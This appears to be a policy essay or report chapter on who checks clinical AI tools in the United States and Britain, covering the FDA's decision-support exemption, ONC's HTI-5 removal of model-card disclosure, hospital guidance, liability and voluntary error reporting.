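DERM's weak point is that its wrongful discharges can go unnoticed. A patient discharged by mistake gets no biopsy, so the error is found only if the patient notices a change and returns to their GP, or if someone later checks the discharges against cancer diagnoses. Without that check, the software's measured sensitivity could be higher than its true sensitivity.

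Doctronic's results have not been measured against usual care. The state argues that Doctronic's renewals are about as well informed as ordinary ones. That may be right, but testing it would require following similar patients who renew in the usual way and counting missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions in both groups. Utah plans to track safety and whether patients keep taking their medicine, but the agreement lasts only 12 months, and doctors were still approving every renewal in May, four months after the launch.

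## Who is responsible for checking clinical AI

Utah decided who would check Doctronic's renewals and when the checks could stop, but most clinical AI in the United States has no such plan. The developer, federal agencies, the supplier of the hospital's records system, the hospital and the doctor can all check these systems, but few of them have a clear legal duty to do so.

A hypothetical diagnostic tool reads the test results, vital signs and notes in a patient's record. It calculates a sepsis score every 15 minutes, and a doctor can also ask its language model for a likely diagnosis. Before a records supplier offers the tool to a hospital as part of its system, the developer has to decide whether either function is a medical device, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a function only if it is a device.

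### Software that the FDA does not review

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the exemption and the FDA's latest reading of it. Exempt software may not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's notes or published guidelines, and support a health professional's decision, so an app that advises patients directly does not qualify. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

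A drug-dosing tool can meet that last condition fairly easily. If it recommends halving a dose, it can display the patient's kidney test result and the guideline that calls for a lower dose at that level, and the doctor can check both in a minute. If a neural network displays only "78% risk", the doctor has no evidence or reasoning to review.

The condition depends on what the developer intends and provides, so a tool does not become a device even if a doctor never opens the guideline. The exemption therefore relies on doctors checking the tool's advice, but nobody has to measure whether they do. The dermatology experiment with CORA gives some reason to worry, because physicians who could read its sources still abandoned many correct answers when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

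In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now exercise "enforcement discretion" if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This means the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software, even though it may legally be a device.

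Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions that had no basis in the statute. The FDA's change on this point is sensible, because a developer should not have to list inferior antibiotics to avoid regulation when guidelines support only one for an infection. Longer lists may not make doctors more careful either. In the sepsis treatment experiment, physicians who saw two or three options did no better than those who saw one.

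The developer is the first to decide that only one recommendation is appropriate. If the developer is wrong, the doctor sees a single recommendation and no sign that there are alternatives. The FDA may not examine the software unless something goes wrong.

### Applying the test to the two functions

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* gives developers a rough rule. Software is likely to be exempt from device oversight if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and makes its reasoning clear. Developers should expect oversight if their software interprets images or signals, gives time-critical directives or does not show its reasoning.

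The sepsis score is probably a device under that rule, because staff need to act on its alerts within hours. A transparent formula would not necessarily change this. Epic's first sepsis model was a weighted sum that hospital administrators could inspect, but a nurse looking after several patients could hardly recalculate it before responding to an alert. The case for exemption would be stronger for a score that listed, each morning, the patients most likely to return to hospital within a month, because staff would have time to read those patients' records before acting.

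The FDA may not have reviewed the sepsis score in a hospital's records system. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on US health policy, points out that many decision-support tools in these systems fall outside the FDA's device review. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations 2026* (2026) adds that no national policy guides the development and adoption of AI that is not a device, and that other federal agencies have only limited powers over it.

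The language model is harder to classify. Suppose a 34-year-old woman has chest pain and breathlessness two days after a long flight, and the model suggests a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, based on her notes. The model works from text, which favors exemption. But pneumonia and a heart problem are also possible, so a single diagnosis does not seem to fit the FDA's new allowance. She may also need urgent treatment, which counts against exemption.

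The developer could have the model list three diagnoses with probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. That is formally a set of options, but many doctors would treat it as one answer.

The model could also list the flight and a fast pulse as reasons to suspect a clot. The doctor can check both facts in the record, which helps her judge the diagnosis however the model reached it. But the explanation doesn't show her what the model left out, and it would sound just as convincing if that included a note that the woman already takes a drug to prevent clots. A developer could reasonably argue that stated reasons and sources satisfy the condition on independent review. The FDA could reasonably reply that a language model's stated reasons may not be the real basis for its answer.

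*(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, stresses that a product's intended use and the developer's marketing still affect whether the FDA regulates it. British regulators take the same approach to AI scribes.

### What FDA review establishes

A developer that treats the sepsis score as a device generally needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it. This may involve less testing than a hospital expects. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new trial in patients.

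In a 2025 research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Devices without reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls.

About 6% of the devices were recalled, an average of three times each. These figures do not prove that clinical testing would have prevented the recalls, because a company that skips such testing may be careless in other ways. A recall can also be a software correction that a company makes before anyone is hurt, and a device with no recall may still have a fault that nobody has noticed. The number of early recalls suggests that some faults became visible only once hospitals started using the devices.

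The day after it issued the new guidance, the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. The older document divided the evidence into three parts. For a sepsis score, the developer would show that its inputs are related to sepsis, that the software processes them correctly, and that the score identifies patients with sepsis in the places where doctors will use it. Epic's first model had plausible inputs, and nobody found an error in its arithmetic, but it did poorly at identifying patients with sepsis in Michigan.

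The withdrawal of the guidance removed a shared description of adequate evidence that hospitals could have used when questioning suppliers, including suppliers of exempt tools. The law on devices did not change, because guidance of this kind is not binding.

### The disclosure rule for records software

A different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, until recently called ASTP), sets requirements for the records system that contains the tool and certifies systems that meet them. Certification is voluntary in principle, but hospitals must use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule*.

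In December 2023 ONC used this influence to make developers disclose more about their predictive tools. The news site Healthcare Dive reported that users would be able to see information such as a tool's proper use, known risks and maintenance. The requirement took effect in January 2025 and covered 31 items by Nonalgorithmic's count, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers of certified software also had to manage the risks of these tools.

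The rule set no minimum accuracy and did not require independent testing. It could still have helped hospitals considering Epic's first sepsis model if it had existed then. A committee that learned how Epic had defined sepsis could have asked how well the model worked before a doctor suspected sepsis, which turned out to be its main weakness.

ONC has abolished the duty. It proposed the change in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule removes both the disclosure and the risk-management requirements. The changes to decision support take effect on 28 December 2026.

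ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, known as model cards, and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The Department of Health and Human Services expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but this estimate covers the whole rule, including many changes unrelated to AI.

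The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the disclosure requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. It also opposed a plan to drop all 13 privacy and security criteria, arguing that this could shift risk and cost from developers to hospitals. ONC conceded on privacy and security but went ahead with removing the model cards.

Low use by clinicians is a weak reason to abolish a model card. In a hospital with 3,000 clinicians and an eight-person committee that decides which tools to buy, the committee could read every card carefully while fewer than 1% of staff ever opened one. Nonalgorithmic explains that some of those who objected to the change made this point. A night-shift nurse has little use for a description of the training data, but the people choosing the tool need it.

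The saving to developers also creates work for hospitals. If a developer saves 200 hours by not preparing a model card, and 500 hospitals each spend 10 hours trying to get the same information, the hospitals spend 5,000 hours. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings instead of lowering prices, so hospitals are unlikely to get cheaper software. They may get better products, but it would be hard to trace the improvement to this change.

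ONC's reliance on other regulators leaves a gap. If the hypothetical diagnosis function is exempt, the FDA does not review it. The discrimination rule requires hospitals and clinicians who receive federal money to take reasonable steps to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex and age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It does not require them to check a tool's general accuracy. Because the duty falls on the hospital, it will have to ask the developer for information that the model card used to provide.

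Some developers will probably continue to publish model cards, since they have already written them for existing products. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that removing a certification requirement does not oblige anyone to remove the feature. A hospital can also demand the 31 items in its purchase contract and again after each update. A chain of 50 hospitals can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital that depends on one supplier for its records may have to accept whatever it is offered.

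According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), ONC said it may revisit aspects of AI oversight in later rules, and it could propose the next set before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether that proposal will contain any new disclosure duty.

### What hospitals are supposed to do

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), both private bodies, published joint guidance on the hospital's part in using AI responsibly. The Joint Commission inspects and accredits US hospitals, and CHAI is an alliance of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance covers governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

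The guidance advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether they tested it on patients like the hospital's own. Hospitals should also monitor the tool after they start using it, more closely where an error could do more harm. For the sepsis score, that would mean testing it on the hospital's own patients and choosing a threshold before any nurse received an alert. The hospital would then need to give someone the job of repeating the test and the authority to switch the score off.

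The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation, although a patient's lawyer might cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital would do. The Joint Commission could make the guidance much more forceful by turning parts of it into accreditation standards, because many hospitals rely on accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. For now, the hospitals most likely to follow the guidance are probably those that already tested their models, which were about six in ten of the hospitals using models in the 2023 survey.

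The guidance also assumed that hospitals could get useful answers from suppliers. When the Joint Commission and CHAI published it, federal rules still required certified software to include much of that information. A hospital that follows the guidance in 2027 will have to rely more on its contract and the supplier's goodwill.

Records of what reviewers do with an AI's output can partly make up for poor information about the AI itself. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, Medicare's prior authorisation pilot. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests the software had not cleared. Human review changed the result for many patients, which nobody could have known if the company had recorded only final decisions. The software was not necessarily wrong about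 all 22, since its job was to pass doubtful cases to a person.

A hospital could keep the same kind of record for a diagnostic tool by noting which suggestions doctors rejected and how long they took to decide. If doctors accept every suggestion within five seconds, the hospital has reason to worry, before any patient is harmed, that they aren't really checking the suggestions.

### How Britain divides the work

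English hospitals and practices have a stronger duty to check clinical AI than American ones. The NHS standard DCB0160, which should have applied to Annie, requires the kind of risk assessment that the Joint Commission and CHAI only recommend.

Since June 2025, Britain has also required device makers to monitor their products more actively and report serious incidents sooner. The MHRA has long planned to move many software products out of Class I, so that an outside body would have to assess them before sale. In July 2026, however, it decided to remove simple AI scribes from device regulation.

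In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare to advise it on a new framework. The commission asked the public and the industry how regulators, companies, health organisations and individuals should share responsibility, and how to keep patients safe as AI products change after approval. These questions matter for a tool like Annie because its supplier controls the model, the practice controls the review, and neither can see the whole process.

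### Who is liable when the checks fail

US courts generally judge a doctor by whether she gave the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have given, and she still has this duty when she uses software. She may have to explain why she did not notice the error if she follows a wrong suggestion, and if she rejects a correct one, the software has left a record of the warning.

In a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI, Bernstein and colleagues tested the effect of such a record by asking members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Half of the participants sided with the patient when an AI had also missed the bleeding, compared with about 73% when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. Participants read a short description and did not hear evidence or deliberate as a jury would, so the percentages are a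 poor guide to real verdicts, though the direction of the effect is believable.

It also gives doctors a reason to follow the AI against their own judgment. With Epic's first sepsis model, only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. A doctor worried about being sued might give antibiotics to all eight, exposing seven to side effects for no benefit. Publishing the false-alarm rate could reduce this pressure. In the brain-bleed experiment, participants who learned that the AI often raised false alarms seemed less inclined to blame the radiologist for disagreeing with it. Doctors therefore have a personal interest in the performance figures that suppliers no longer have to disclose.

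The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants doctors to share responsibility for clinical AI with its developers and the organisations that use it. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, describes a brief the AMA released around the start of November that assigns separate responsibilities to each group. The AMA argues that doctors should not be expected to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when they do not control much of how it is developed and used.

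The AMA, which represents doctors, has wanted to limit their liability for some time. Imaging Technology News' *AMA Issues New Principles for AI Development, Deployment and Use* reports the same aim in an earlier set of principles. But at an AMA panel covered in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, a speaker named Curtis told physicians that they were "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and also called for mandatory disclosure by developers.

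These positions are compatible if each party is responsible for what it can find out. In the case of the woman with chest pain, only the developer knows which patients it used to test the language model. The hospital can discover that the model fails when notes from a particular clinic arrive in an unusual format. The doctor can ask the woman whether she takes regular medicines. It would be fair to blame the doctor for failing to ask that question, but not for a fault in the training data.

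A policy brief does not change the law, however. A developer's contract may limit what it owes the hospital, and a patient usually has no contract with the developer. She may also struggle to prove that the software caused her injury, because a doctor made the final decision. The doctor and the hospital are easier to sue, regardless of their share of the fault. In December 2025 the health department asked for views on how to regulate clinical AI, including liability, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark A Strategic Pivot In Federal Health IT Policy*.

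In June the AMA also adopted a policy of working with regulators, developers and medical societies on standards for validating and explaining decision-support systems. Agreed standards might help courts more than a general statement of shared responsibility, because a judge could ask whether the developer had carried out a particular test.

### Reporting errors

Liability deals with one injured patient at a time, while a reporting system can reveal that several hospitals have the same problem. Medical device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, and about certain malfunctions. Makers of exempt decision-support software have no equivalent duty. If the imaginary language model leaves a clot off its list of diagnoses, the hospital may tell the supplier, but neither has to tell the FDA just because the software made a mistake.

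ECRI, a non-profit that works on patient safety, has started to fill this gap. In *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, Taylor (2026) reported in August that health care providers could now use ECRI's network to report risks related to AI. The Joint Commission and CHAI also encourage hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to outside organisations. Confidentiality helps because hospitals that fear lawsuits have a good reason not to report.

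Voluntary reports can reveal a type of fault but not how common it is. Thirty reports about one product and three about another may mean only that ten times as many hospitals use the first. A useful report would include the software version, the AI's output and what the clinician did with it. Without those details, an investigator could not tell whether an update had already fixed the problem.

People are also more likely to report some mistakes than others. A nurse can see an invented diagnosis of diabetes in the record and question it. But when a sepsis score stays low in a patient who is getting worse, no alert sounds, and staff may attribute a late diagnosis to the difficulty of the case. Hospitals can find such failures only by checking the past scores of patients who had sepsis. Voluntary reporting therefore adds to local monitoring but can't replace it.

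### The case for lighter rules

There are good reasons not to send every clinical tool through a long federal review. Sepsis kills quickly, and a useful warning system can't help patients while it is waiting for approval. Small developers may not be able to afford the process, which would leave the market to a few large suppliers. Developers also update software often, so a regulator could spend months reviewing a version that hospitals have already replaced.

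Hospitals using Epic's revised sepsis model needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases, so a federal reviewer could not have approved one setting that suited them all. If accuracy depends so much on local patients and records, it makes sense to put more of the checking effort into local testing.

Local testing needs information and staff, and federal policy has just made the information harder to get. Regulators can defend exempting a simple tool from device review or ending a disclosure rule, but it is much harder to defend doing both for the same tool. They can justify the exemption by saying that clinicians and hospitals will check the tool, and the end of disclosure by saying that another agency looks after safety, but that agency does not review the exempted tool.

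Each party may rely on another's check instead of doing its own. A doctor may assume that her hospital tested a risk score before introducing it, while the hospital relies on a large supplier whose contract makes the hospital responsible for deciding whether the tool is suitable. If three parties each had an independent 50% chance of catching a fault, about one fault in eight would get past all of them. If the same three parties checked less carefully because of one another, and each caught only 10% of faults, nearly three in four would get through.

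This can happen without anyone being reckless. Each party can reasonably think the next one is better placed to check, and hospitals with little money have the most reason to hope so. A short model card would not solve that problem, but it would cost little compared with a device review and would at least list the tests the supplier had never done. ONC could restore model cards in its next rule, written for the committees that buy these tools.
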